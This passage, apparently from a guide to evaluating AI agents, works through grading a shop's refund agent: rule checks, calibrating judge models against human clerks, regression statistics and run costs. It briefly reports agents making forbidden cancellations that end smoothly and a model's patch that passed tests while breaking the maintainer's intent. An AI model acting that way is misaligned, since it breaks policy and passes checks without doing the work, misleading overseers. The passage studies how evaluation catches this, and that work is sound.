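Evaluators can address most of Anthropic's objection by setting strict rules for a few steps and leaving the agent free everywhere else. The verification rule passes run A, run D and any other safe route a future model might find. Anthropic's own refund sketch requires certain calls, so its objection is to prescribing whole sequences. The same rules catch policy breaches that don't show in the end state, and tracing claims to tool results catches many unsupported statements.

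Gurram's code works in much this way. For each type of task, it requires certain calls and sometimes an order, such as checking the calendar before adding an event that depends on a free slot. It also checks the arguments, the final state and the values in the answer, but it allows other lookups. On 85 trajectories that three people had also graded, the code disagreed with the majority in 18 cases. Gurram compared these with the correct tool results, which supported the code in 16 cases and the people in none. The people had seen only the vague reference texts. The tasks came from 38 simple templates, so the shop's own rules will probably be harder to write.

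Rules can also be wrong. If the shop requires a `find_order` call before every payment, an agent that looks up an order once and then refunds two items from it will wrongly fail. The shop can catch such mistakes by testing the grader on runs whose correct result is known. Runs A and D should pass, runs B and C should fail, and each new rule should come with a few examples of runs that should pass and runs that should fail.

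A trajectory can follow every written rule and still be bad work. Cao and colleagues point out that their method can't detect breaches of norms that nobody has written down. An experienced refund clerk might notice that a customer has reported five cracked kettles in a month, even if no rule in the shop's policy covers that. Disputes involving several orders raise more such questions than routine refunds do, so for them the shop will have to rely more on judge models and on staff who can tell when a judge is wrong.

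## Human review and the calibration of judge models

If the shop uses a judge model to grade disputes, people have to grade the same runs to measure how often the judge is wrong. People also check the tasks and the graders, decide cases where graders disagree or the policy is unclear, and read trajectories for failures that nobody has written a rule for, such as the customer with five cracked kettles. Approving live refunds is part of running the agent rather than evaluating it.

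Anthropic doesn't trust a score until someone has read some of the trajectories behind it. In a failed run, the reader looks for a mistake by the agent. If there isn't one, the grader probably rejected a valid solution. Passed runs need reading too, and the clearest evidence for that comes from software.

### Code that passes its tests and fails review

In a study by METR (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches and said whether they would merge them. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's hidden tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

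METR used that 68% as its baseline, so an agent with a 34% merge rate scores 50%. On average, merge rates were 24 percentage points below test scores with this adjustment and 35 points below without it. Some rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the bug.

The gap is less certain than METR's error bars suggest, because the error bars leave out the uncertainty in the baseline, which was estimated from 47 patches. If the true baseline were 55%, near the bottom of its plausible range, the gap would shrink to about 16 points. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each agent had a single attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. METR therefore doesn't interpret the result as a limit on what agents can do.

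The maintainers also reviewed failed patches for 27 bug reports and found that the tests had rejected valid work for only one. OpenAI found more such errors in its audit, but it looked only at tasks that a strong model struggled with. Tests can be too strict because programmers write them to validate one specific change, as OpenAI explains elsewhere.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, builds the maintainers' standards into the grading. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) reports that maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote down what would make them refuse a patch. A patch that fails any of these *blockers* scores zero, while other patches earn weighted credit for the criteria they meet, including softer ones such as readability. Code checks the criteria that can be tested automatically, and a language model grades the rest.

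In one task, the agent has to send every warning in a program through a new function. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the others directly to the error output. The program prints the same text either way, so an ordinary test would pass. But if somebody later changed where the function sends its text, only the first line would go to the new place, so the maintainer's criterion blocks the patch.

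Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43% more blockers, and the best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. This score is not a merge rate, because it includes partial credit and no maintainer reviews the individual patches. Its validity therefore depends on how well the criteria capture a maintainer's judgment. To test the criteria, each task's author tries to pass with a deliberately wrong solution, then writes a valid but unusual one to see whether it fails. The shop can test its refund rubric in the same way.

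Maintainers also miss faults. Cognition's audits often found subtle ones in the changes that projects had merged, and its reference solutions differ from the merged changes in 80% of the new tasks.

### Drawing and reviewing a sample

For the shop, the equivalent of a maintainer is an experienced refund clerk. Suppose the clerks review 100 runs drawn at random and another 30 flagged for reasons such as a conflict between the judge and the database check or an unusually long series of tool calls. The flagged runs help the clerks find faults but can't show how common those faults are. If 22 of the random runs and 15 of the flagged ones are bad, the best estimate of the failure rate is 22%. Pooling the two samples would raise the estimate to 28%.

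The clerks need a written rubric with separate questions, because an agent can make the right decision about changing the database and still misquote a rule. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) asked three questions about 120 runs of τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks: whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone.

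Two clerks then label every run independently, without seeing the judge's verdict or the agent's version. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) gave its three reviewers exactly the information that its judge model had, so that the comparison measured only how the reviewers and the judge read the same evidence. The shop, however, wants to know whether the judge's verdict is correct, and the judge may be wrong because its input left something out. The clerks should therefore see everything relevant, including the policy, each tool result and the changes in the database.

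Reviewers will disagree fairly often. Im's two reviewers differed on at least one question in 62 of the 120 runs. They went through these runs together, wrote down a reason for each final label and kept the original labels. The shop should keep its original labels too, because the final labels alone don't show how uncertain the labelling was.

### Agreement and kappa

Suppose the clerks' final labels for the 100 random runs compare with the judge's verdicts like this:

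| | Clerks pass | Clerks fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Judge fails | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

The judge agrees with the clerks on 82 runs, but a judge that passed every run would agree with them on 78.

*Cohen's kappa* measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. If the two sets of verdicts were unrelated but had the same totals, both would pass 0.80 × 0.78 = 62.4% of runs and both would fail 0.20 × 0.22 = 4.4%, for a chance agreement of 66.8%. Then

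kappa = (0.82 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668) = 0.46.

Perfect agreement gives 1, and the judge that passes everything gets 0.

Kappa treats both kinds of error alike, so the shop needs two more figures. *Sensitivity* is the share of good runs that the judge passes, here 70/78 = 0.90. *Specificity* is the share of bad runs that it fails, here 12/22 = 0.55. This judge passes nearly half of the bad runs, which matters more to a shop that pays out money than the 82% agreement does.

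Kappa also depends on how common passes are. Im's reviewers met once to align their criteria for policy compliance, and their raw agreement then rose from 65% to 74%. Kappa stayed at 0.31, because both had begun to pass more runs and chance agreement had risen too. Publishing the four counts is safest, because readers can calculate everything else from them.

### Correcting the judge's pass rate

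A judge's pass rate mixes good runs that it rightly passes with bad runs that it wrongly passes. If p is the true share of good runs,

observed = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for p gives

p = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for judge models.

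Suppose the judge grades 1,000 runs a month, and its pass rate falls from 80% to 70%. With unrounded error rates, the corrected figures are

(0.80 + 0.545 − 1) / 0.443 = 78%

(0.70 + 0.545 − 1) / 0.443 = 55%.

The judge passes 90% of good runs and 45% of bad ones, so its pass rate falls by less than half as much as the true pass rate. A 10-point fall in the judge's pass rate therefore corresponds to a true fall of about 23 points.

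The 55% estimate is very imprecise, mainly because the specificity comes from only 22 bad runs. Lee and colleagues' formula for a 95% confidence interval, which allows for errors in both the new verdicts and the labels, gives a range of about 30% to 76%. If the clerks labelled 100 of the new runs themselves, they could estimate the pass rate to within about 10 points without using the judge.

Lee and colleagues calculate when a corrected judge does better than the same number of human labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and the judge grades an unlimited number of runs, their sum minus 1 must exceed about 0.71, and even then the judge does better only when the pass rate is near the middle of the range. The shop's judge reaches 0.44. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers, was good enough, though a small model was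 on another benchmark. The shop should base its headline pass rate on the clerks' grades and use this judge as an inexpensive way to detect possible problems and select runs worth reading.

More labelled failures would make the correction more precise, but they have to be weighted. Suppose the clerks label 50 runs that the judge passed and 50 that it failed. At the rates in the table, they would find about 44 good runs in the first batch and 20 in the second. The raw counts give a sensitivity of 0.69 and a specificity of 0.83, both badly wrong. Weighting the batches by the shares of all runs that the judge passed and failed, 80% and 20%, gives the correct values of 0.90 and 0.55.

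### When the judge's errors change

The correction assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on new runs as on the labelled ones. If they are, the correction still works when the agent gets better or worse, unlike some other methods.

But suppose the shop switches to a new model that writes tersely. The agent still handles 78% of runs properly, but the judge wrongly fails more of them because of the style, and its sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.77. The share of runs the judge passes drops to 70%, and the formula, which still assumes a sensitivity of 0.90, gives an estimate of 55% when the true rate is still 78%.

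*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a test in which two judge models graded Gemma 3's and Qwen 2.5's answers to biology exam questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges' raw scores put it 12 to 13 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 22 and 33 points. The judges were much less accurate on Gemma 3's answers than on Qwen's.

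A method that used labels from each model's own answers ranked the models correctly but estimated Gemma 3's lead at 13 to 15 points. Fiedler chose biology as a bad case to contrast with a milder one in mathematics, so failures this large may be uncommon. But even in mathematics, where the two models were almost equal, the shared correction showed a clear winner.

The shop therefore needs new labels whenever the agent's model or the rubric changes. It may also need them when the mix of tasks changes. If the judge is worse at disputes than at routine refunds, a larger share of disputes will lower its overall accuracy. Replacing the judge takes less work, because the shop can run the new judge on the stored trajectories and compare its verdicts with the existing labels.

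### How judge models do on agent trajectories

Published measurements of judge accuracy vary widely. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) tested 12 judges against expert labels for 1,302 web-agent trajectories. Even the most precise judge was wrong about roughly 30% of the runs it passed. The benchmarks' own rule-based graders were wrong about only 16% of the runs they passed, but they missed 44% of the real successes. A team that replaces strict rules with a judge may therefore miss fewer successes but pass more failures.

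Im's results are worse. A judge built on GPT-4.1-mini, which read the conversation and the tool calls but not the policy, repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but wrongly passed 39.9% of all runs. The reviewers failed about 43% of runs, so the judge's specificity was only about 0.08, too low for any correction to make its verdicts usable. A team that checked only the judge's consistency would have missed this problem.

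In 11 of Im's labelled runs, the agent made a change that the policy didn't allow, such as cancelling a booking it should have kept. The judge passed all 11, whether or not it was given the policy. The strongest judge Im tested passed 6 without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct runs. A simple rule caught all 11 without a model by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one had happened. The shop can write that rule for any request where it knows in advance whether a refund is due.

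Judges do much better with narrow questions. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), a judge that checked one subgoal at a time, with grading notes, reached a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92 with a human rater, although the study counted ambiguous cases as agreement. *ClawTrack* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 score single turns against a rubric that described each level, and kappa was 0.85, close to the 0.87 among three human experts. Kraishan got a kappa of 0.47 when asking a judge to sort agents' reactions to faulty tools into three classes, and narrowing the question to whether the agent had treated the result as a problem raised it to 0.69.

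Some of these studies also used newer judges than Im's main one, so their results may not be due entirely to the narrow questions. Agreement on single criteria overstates agreement on whole runs. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone agents, the judge and people agreed on 95.7% of criteria. If a run had to meet ten criteria and the errors were independent, the judge would match people on all ten in 64% of runs. Errors tend to cluster, so the real figure is probably higher.

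*iOSWorld* (2026) compared several judges with people's verdicts on 128 phone-agent runs. Larger judges didn't agree more closely with people, and neither did judges from the agent's own model family. One judge, based on GPT-5.4, rejected too many runs. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), the judge usually erred in the other direction, giving full marks for criteria that psychologists considered only partly met. Since judges can err in either direction, the shop can't rely on another study for its own judge's error rates.

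### The limits of reviewers

All these figures treat the human label as the truth, but people reading the same run often disagree. Kappa between Im's two reviewers was 0.69 for whether the agent had handled the request, 0.48 for whether it was right to change the database and 0.31 for policy compliance. Their meeting about criteria did little to improve agreement on policy compliance. ClawTrack's experts show that people can agree closely when they have a detailed rubric and a narrow question, so the shop can probably reduce disagreement a lot on questions such as whether the agent stated the right deadline, and much less on whether it was fair to the customer. The shop should report the clerks' agreement with each other next to the judge's agreement with them, because a judge at 0.46 looks poor if the clerks reach 0.87, but not if they reach 0.50.

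Reviewers miss things when they are tired. Anthropic lists fatigue among the weaknesses of reading trajectories by hand but gives no figures for it. The shop can measure it with little extra work by having a clerk unknowingly relabel a few runs in later sessions. If the second labels often differ from the first, the sessions are too long or the rubric is too vague.

The length of a run is harder to deal with. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) covers agents that operate a computer for hundreds of steps, where a reviewer has to work out what each step was for and whether it was possible at that point. Refund conversations are far shorter, but one wrong payment can still be hard to find among the dozens of calls in a dispute over several orders. Code can list the payments and database changes at the top of the page. A judge model can also mark the turn where the agent probably went wrong, but only in the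 flagged runs, since a hint would spoil the blind comparison in the random sample.

Agents also sound confident. Im describes a case in which an agent made a forbidden cancellation and the conversation ended politely and smoothly. The judge passed it, but the human reviewers, who could see the tool calls and the policy, did not. People do worse without such evidence, as Gurram's graders did when they had only vague reference texts. The shop can show its clerks the database changes first and the agent's closing message last. This order adds no expense, though nobody seems to have measured how much it helps.

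Finally, experts are scarce. METR's four maintainers covered only 3 of the benchmark's 12 projects. Teams can save experts' time by having them write the rubric and settle disputed cases while trained staff label the rest. The shop has experts on hand, because its clerks decide refunds every day. A hospital testing an agent that orders drugs would still need doctors to write the rubric and settle disputes, and would struggle to find routine cases it could safely leave to anyone else.

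## Regression suites for agents whose results vary

Any change to the refund agent can break something that used to work, so the shop reruns its regression suite after each change. The suite consists of tasks the agent already handles, and its pass rate should be close to 100% so that a real drop is easy to see. Anthropic contrasts a regression suite with a capability test, which consists of tasks the agent struggles with and should start at a low pass rate. The shop needs a separate score for each, because a version that resolves five more disputes but fails five routine refunds it used to handle has the same combined total as before.

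### How tasks enter and leave

Once the agent handles a kind of dispute well, some of the capability-test tasks for it can move to the regression suite, to test whether the agent still handles it reliably. A few passes aren't enough to justify the move, because a task that has passed 20 times in a row could still have a failure rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. Gemini CLI is Google's command-line coding agent, and under its *Behavioral Evaluations & EDK Guide*, developers can't label a new test "always passes" until nightly runs have shown that it is stable.

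Other tasks come from incidents. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a program that records the input and output each time an agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. A developer can later replay the run using most of the recorded results while one part runs live with new code. One of the paper's six incidents is a refund that used the order number as the amount. Without a price limit in `issue_refund`, the same mistake in the shop would refund the customer $1,187 for the $42 kettle. The replay sends the recorded request to the repaired tool and checks that the tool refuses it.

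For all six incidents, these tests failed the old code and passed both the repaired code and harmless edits. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together and used a scripted stand-in for the model, so the result shows that the method works but not how many faults it would catch. A replay also can't show whether next month's model will request $1,187 again. The shop should get two tests from each incident: a replay for the tool's code, and an ordinary task that the agent attempts from scratch several times.

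A task shouldn't leave the suite just because it always passes. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) tested a milder shortcut on 574 past runs of a company's data-analysis agent, whose 519-question benchmark takes about three hours. The shortcut was to skip the questions with the most stable results and assume each would get its usual result. With about 69% of the questions still running, the estimated score was off by an average of 1.54 percentage points. Running about the same number of questions, chosen to cover the whole range of difficulty, reduced the average error to 0.73 points. The shortcut is worse for a regression suite than these averages suggest, because assuming that a task passes hides any new failure.

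The shop should retire a task when its expected outcome is no longer right or when the tool it tests has been removed. If the shop shortens the time for reporting damage from 30 days to 14, a customer who reports a cracked kettle after 20 days should now get a refusal, and the old task would penalise a correct agent. Someone has to make these decisions, and Anthropic has had most success with a dedicated team that runs the infrastructure while product teams and subject experts write most of the tasks.

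### What should trigger a rerun

| Change | Example in the shop |
|---|---|
| Model | A newer version from the same company |
| Prompt | One added sentence asking for shorter replies |
| Tool | A new `issue_store_credit` tool, or a reworded description |
| Harness | A new rule for trimming long conversations |
| Settings | A different temperature or amount of reasoning |
| Documents | New wording in the pages behind `read_policy` |
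| Provider update | No change by the shop, but different behaviour from the same model name |

*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) lists most of these for systems built on language models. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) also lists major updates to the documents.

Provider updates are the hardest to notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a monitor that sent an hourly request to each of 189 model services for more than four months and compared the probabilities of the first token in the reply. It detected 37 likely changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. Such a monitor can detect a change but not whether the answers are worse, so the shop should also rerun its suite on a schedule, as it does with its tool-contract tests.

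Even then, the cause of a failure may be unclear. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), code that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for a database task passed every test one day and failed one of them the next. The paper suggests the provider made an unannounced change, but with so few runs, ordinary variation could explain the failure just as well.

### One failure in thirty tasks

An agent can fail a test it usually passes even when nobody has changed anything, so one failure is not enough reason to block a change. In most software testing it is enough, because the same code gives the same result every time. Suppose the shop's suite has 30 tasks and the agent passes each one 99% of the time. The whole suite will pass 0.99³⁰ = 74% of the time, so 26% of suite runs will contain at least one failure without any change to the agent. If each task is run three times, 60% will. Engineers who see that many false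 alarms will soon ignore the suite.

Software teams often handle unreliable tests by retrying a failed test and accepting a later pass. With an agent, that would hide the regressions the shop most needs to find. If a change lowers the agent's success rate on a task from 99% to 70%, the agent will still pass at least once in three attempts 97% of the time. Retrying measures pass@3 instead of pass^k, the measure the shop cares about.

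The overall score has the opposite weakness. If a new prompt breaks all five late-delivery tasks in a suite of 100, the total falls by only five points and doesn't show where the problem is. Muse and colleagues recommend checking *slices*, which are groups of related tasks on which the agent performs consistently. Their program forms the slices from records of the agent's behavior, then runs the new version on a few tasks from each to estimate which slices the change has affected. On software repair tasks, it ranked the affected slices higher than a random order did. The shop has few enough rules to group its tasks by hand.

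However, each slice tested adds another chance of a false alarm. If the shop tests ten slices with a 5% false-alarm rate for each, about 40% of harmless changes will trigger at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% by the number of slices keeps the overall rate at or below 5%, but detecting a real fall in any one slice then requires stronger evidence.

### Comparing two versions task by task

Suppose the suite has grown to 100 tasks. The old version passed 97 and the new one passes 92. Six tasks newly fail, one newly passes, and the other 93 have the same result as before.

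The exact form of McNemar's test uses only the seven tasks that changed. If the two versions were equally good, each of those tasks would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as six to one, in either direction, is

p = 2 × (1 + 7) / 2⁷ = 0.125.

The 1 counts the way all seven tasks can go in one direction, the 7 counts the ways exactly one can differ, and the factor of 2 allows for both directions. Equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in eight, so the shop hasn't yet established that the new version is worse. Eight new failures and one new pass would give p = 0.039. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) works through that same split with only 20 tasks, and the p-value is the same because tasks with unchanged results don't affect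 it.

With so few changed tasks, the exact calculation matters. The usual approximation without a correction gives a p-value of 0.059 for the six-to-one split, less than half the exact figure. Even on a large benchmark, the two methods can give results on opposite sides of the usual 5% threshold. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared two models on about 10,000 questions and got 0.049 from the approximation and 0.054 from the exact test. Pairing is still worthwhile because, across 40 comparisons of models, the paired test needed a median of 2.15 times fewer questions than a formula for unrelated sets.

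A p-value of 0.125 doesn't show that the new version is as good as the old one, either. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from about 0 to 10 points, so the true fall could be twice what the shop saw. The quickest next step is to read the six failed trajectories. If the agent skipped `read_policy` in all six, the engineers have found their regression and don't need a lower p-value to confirm it.

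Old results can help too. If many earlier runs have shown that the old version passes 97% of these tasks, an equally good version would fail eight or more of the 100 only about 1% of the time. Eight failures are then much stronger evidence of a regression than they would be in a comparison of two single runs, where luck also affects the old version's score. This assumes that the provider and the test environment haven't changed, so the shop should occasionally rerun the old version alongside the new one.

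### Undecided as a third verdict

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes three verdicts, because the evidence is sometimes too weak to pass or fail an agent. An agent passes if the whole confidence interval for its success rate is at or above a threshold, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is otherwise undecided. With a threshold of 85%, an agent that succeeds in 90% of runs is undecided after 50 or 100 runs but passes after 200, because the lower end of the interval is then above 85%. A person reviews any undecided version.

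The shop doesn't have to fix the number of runs in advance. Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, from the 1940s, checks the evidence after every run and stops when it is strong enough. Suppose the shop wants to distinguish a success rate of 90%, which it would accept, from one of 80%, which it wouldn't, with a 5% chance of error each way. After s successes and f failures, the results are

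(0.8/0.9)ˢ × (0.2/0.1)ᶠ

times as likely at 80% as at 90%. The agent fails the test when this ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19 and passes when it falls to 1/19. Each failure doubles the ratio, so five straight failures bring it to 32 and settle the matter. Each success multiplies it by 8/9, and 25 straight successes bring it just below 1/19. One failure cancels out about six successes.

Real results are usually mixed, so the test takes longer. It needs about 72 runs on average if the true rate is 90% and about 60 if it is 80%, while a test with a fixed number of runs and the same error rates needs about 130. If the true rate is 85%, the test can take many runs and end either way, so the shop should set a maximum number of runs and return "undecided" if the test reaches it. The shop should also draw the tasks in random order, because a batch of easy ones at the start could end the test too soon.

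Ordinary p-values don't allow this kind of early stopping. If the shop recalculated McNemar's p after every few tasks and stopped as soon as it fell below 5%, it would raise false alarms much more than 5% of the time.

A related method, described in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), compares several candidate versions at once with the current version on shared tasks. It returns a candidate that is good enough, "none better" or "undecided". When a model repeatedly rewrote its own prompt, the method decided every round correctly, using an average of 19.4% of the possible scores. But it treats the one score for each version and task as final, so a candidate that passed a task by luck counts as having solved it. The shop should therefore still repeat the winner's runs.

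### Fingerprints of behaviour

Bhardwaj's *AgentAssay*, from March 2026, combines Wald's test with a way to get more information from each run. A pass-or-fail grade reduces a whole trajectory to one bit, so AgentAssay also turns it into a *behavioural fingerprint*, 14 numbers describing features such as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, how long its output was and what the run cost. A statistical test then checks whether the average fingerprints of two versions of the agent differ by more than their normal variation.

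Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials with five models on shopping, customer support and coding tasks, at a total cost of $227. One part of the study compared ways of checking for regressions:

| Method | New runs per check | Cost per check | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 100 | $0.287 | 0% |
| Wald's test | 22 | $0.064 | 0% |
| Wald's test with fingerprints | 20.3 | $0.059 | 86% |
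| Full system, using recorded runs | 0 | $0 | 94% |

These results are weaker than they look. The agents succeeded in every run, so the pass rate never fell, and the 0% for the first two methods isn't a failure. The 86% measures sensitivity to changes in behaviour, not the share of harmful changes caught. Experiments with planted regressions were still in preparation.

The perfect pass rate also explains why Wald's test stopped after 22 runs every time. Unbroken success is close to the test's best case, so the shop should expect a saving smaller than 78% from an agent that sometimes fails. The tasks were also short, with four of the five models averaging fewer than 150 tokens per run.

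The 100% saving comes from reanalysing recorded runs, which can answer questions about a version that has already run, such as whether it ever broke a rule. Reanalysis can't show whether a new version is worse, because that version has no recorded runs yet. Bhardwaj says elsewhere in the paper that regression checks still need live runs of the new version and can reuse only the old version's recordings.

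*RADE* (2026) proposes a simpler measure of behavioural change, the share of requests for which two versions choose a different kind of outcome, such as answering or handing over to a person. It treats a difference as a reason to inspect those requests, since the new version may have improved. A changed fingerprint is also a reason to inspect, but fingerprints can miss serious changes. A fingerprint counts tool calls without recording their order, so an agent that verifies a customer after paying her has almost the same fingerprint as one that verifies her first. Looking up an order twice changes the fingerprint, even though it is harmless.

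### How Claude Code got worse

In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had got worse. Fortune covered the complaints on 14 April (Nolan, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, 2026). Nine days later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes: one to a setting, one to the harness and one to the prompt.

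On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits for most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company reversed the change.

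On 26 March, engineers tried to make it cheaper to resume a session after a break of more than an hour. The harness was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when the user came back, but a bug made it delete reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The bug also stopped the system from reusing stored input, which probably explains why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

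This change had passed reviews by people and software, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

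On 16 April, Anthropic tried to make its new model, Opus 4.7, less wordy by adding an instruction to the prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

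The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its staff reproduced the problems.

A larger suite would have helped most with the prompt. A drop of three percentage points is easy to miss, and the shop would need to run each of its 100 tasks about 21 times with each version to detect one reliably. Catching the idle-session bug required a different kind of task, in which the user leaves for an hour and comes back. The shop could write a similar one, in which a customer fails the identity check, returns two hours later and asks again for her money. The tests had already shown the loss of quality from the change in reasoning effort, which Anthropic considered acceptable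 in exchange for speed but its users did not.

Anthropic's remedies cover all three. More of its staff will use the exact public version. It will run a broad set of tests for each model on every change to the prompt, and engineers will continue to measure the effect of individual lines. Instructions meant for one model will apply only to that model. Changes that might trade quality for something else will get a longer trial period, more tests and a gradual rollout. Anthropic is also improving its automated code reviewer, after finding that Opus 4.7 could spot the idle-session bug when it had all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 could not.

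### Small tests of single actions

In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (2026), Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman describe another approach. They found that developers often don't know why a coding agent's score on a large benchmark moves by a few points. They therefore add *behavioural tests*, which each check one observable action. For example, a test might give the agent a question about today's weather and check that it searches the web instead of answering from memory. Another might give it an unclear request and check that it asks a question before it starts.

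Mullen and Gunderman suggest starting with one recent mistake and writing a test for the action that went wrong. Simple tasks can have a strict check, while complex ones need a looser check on the result. With enough of these tests, a model can rewrite the agent's prompt until a failing test passes, while the other tests catch new faults. This could easily overfit the prompt to the tests, so the shop would need to test the new prompt on held-out tasks.

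They also advise against blocking a change because of a single run. Google runs the tests in batches and tracks the pass rates over time. That suits most of the refund suite, where one clumsy explanation in a hundred runs means little. But even one run with a payment made without a successful identity check should hold up the release until somebody has read the trajectory, because no rate of that failure is acceptable to the shop.

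## What the tests cost and when to run each

The refund agent costs an average of $0.40 a run, both with customers and in tests. The shop needs that figure to decide which agent to deploy and how much testing it can afford.

### The price of a single run

Most of the $0.40 pays for tokens. The harness resends the whole conversation with every call, so the model reads the same text many times in one run. Providers charge much less for *cached* input, which is text they have kept from a recent call. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million tokens of new input, $0.40 per million of cached input and $40 per million of output.

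The cracked kettle case takes five model calls, four that request a tool and one that writes to the customer. Suppose the first call sends 10,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and conversation. Each reply is 1,200 tokens long, and each reply and its tool result together add 2,000 tokens to the next call.

| | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 18,000 | $0.14 |
| Cached input | 52,000 | $0.02 |
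| Output | 6,000 | $0.24 |
| Total | 76,000 | $0.40 |

The run would cost $0.80 if all 70,000 input tokens were charged at full price, so a shop that ignores caching will overestimate its costs. Testing can also lead it to underestimate them, because a simulated customer replies at once, while a real one may spend an hour looking for her order number, and by then the provider may have deleted the cached text.

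Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* includes cached input in its cost per task but leaves out infrastructure, engineering and supervision, which the shop also has to pay for. For each run, the shop should record the three kinds of token, any fees for outside services such as an identity check, the time taken, the number of retries and the staff minutes spent on the case. Milletarì and Kundu recommend reporting tool calls, retries and tokens next to the success rate, because an agent can reach the right result after many wasteful attempts. Recording tokens as well as dollars lets the shop recalculate the cost of old runs when prices change.

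An average can hide a few very expensive runs. A mean of $0.40 could come from 95 runs at $0.25 and five at $3.25, so 5% of the runs would account for about 40% of the bill. A limit on steps might remove most of that expense. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that token and computing use varied widely between runs. The shop should therefore report the median and 95th percentile along with the mean, for both cost and waiting time.

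### Cost per success and cost per request

Suppose the shop is choosing between agent A, which it has been testing, and a cheaper agent B. Each time either agent fails, an employee spends $5 worth of time fixing the problem.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per run | $0.40 | $0.15 |
| Requests resolved | 88.5% | 70% |
| Cost per success | $0.45 | $0.21 |
| Staff time for failures, per request | $0.58 | $1.50 |
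| Total cost per request | $0.98 | $1.65 |

The total cost of a request is the cost of the run plus the failure rate times $5, the cost of a failure. On this measure, A is cheaper than B by $0.67 per request. B costs less than half as much as A per success (the cost of a run divided by the success rate), but that figure leaves out what a failure costs beyond the run itself. B would be the better choice only if a failure cost less than about $1.35, as it might for an agent that suggests search terms.

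The $5 is an average over very different failures. If 2% of A's requests ended in a wrong $42 refund that the shop never recovered, and B made no such mistakes, A would cost an extra $0.84 per request, which would make B cheaper. The shop should estimate separate costs for a needless handover, a wrong refusal and a wrong payment. It should also add the cost of staff time for correct handovers, even though they count as successes.

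### Plots of cost against accuracy

With more than two agents, a plot is easier to read than a table. Each agent is a point, with cost on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, so the best agents are towards the upper left. An agent is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other agent matches or beats it on both measures and beats it on at least one, and a buyer can ignore any agent that isn't on the frontier.

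Comparing an agent with a mix of two others can rule out a few more. Suppose agent C costs $0.30 and resolves 78% of requests. It is cheaper than A and more accurate than B, but if the shop sent a random 60% of requests to A and the rest to B, it would also pay $0.30 on average and would resolve 81%. Some plots therefore join the best points with straight lines and exclude any agent below them.

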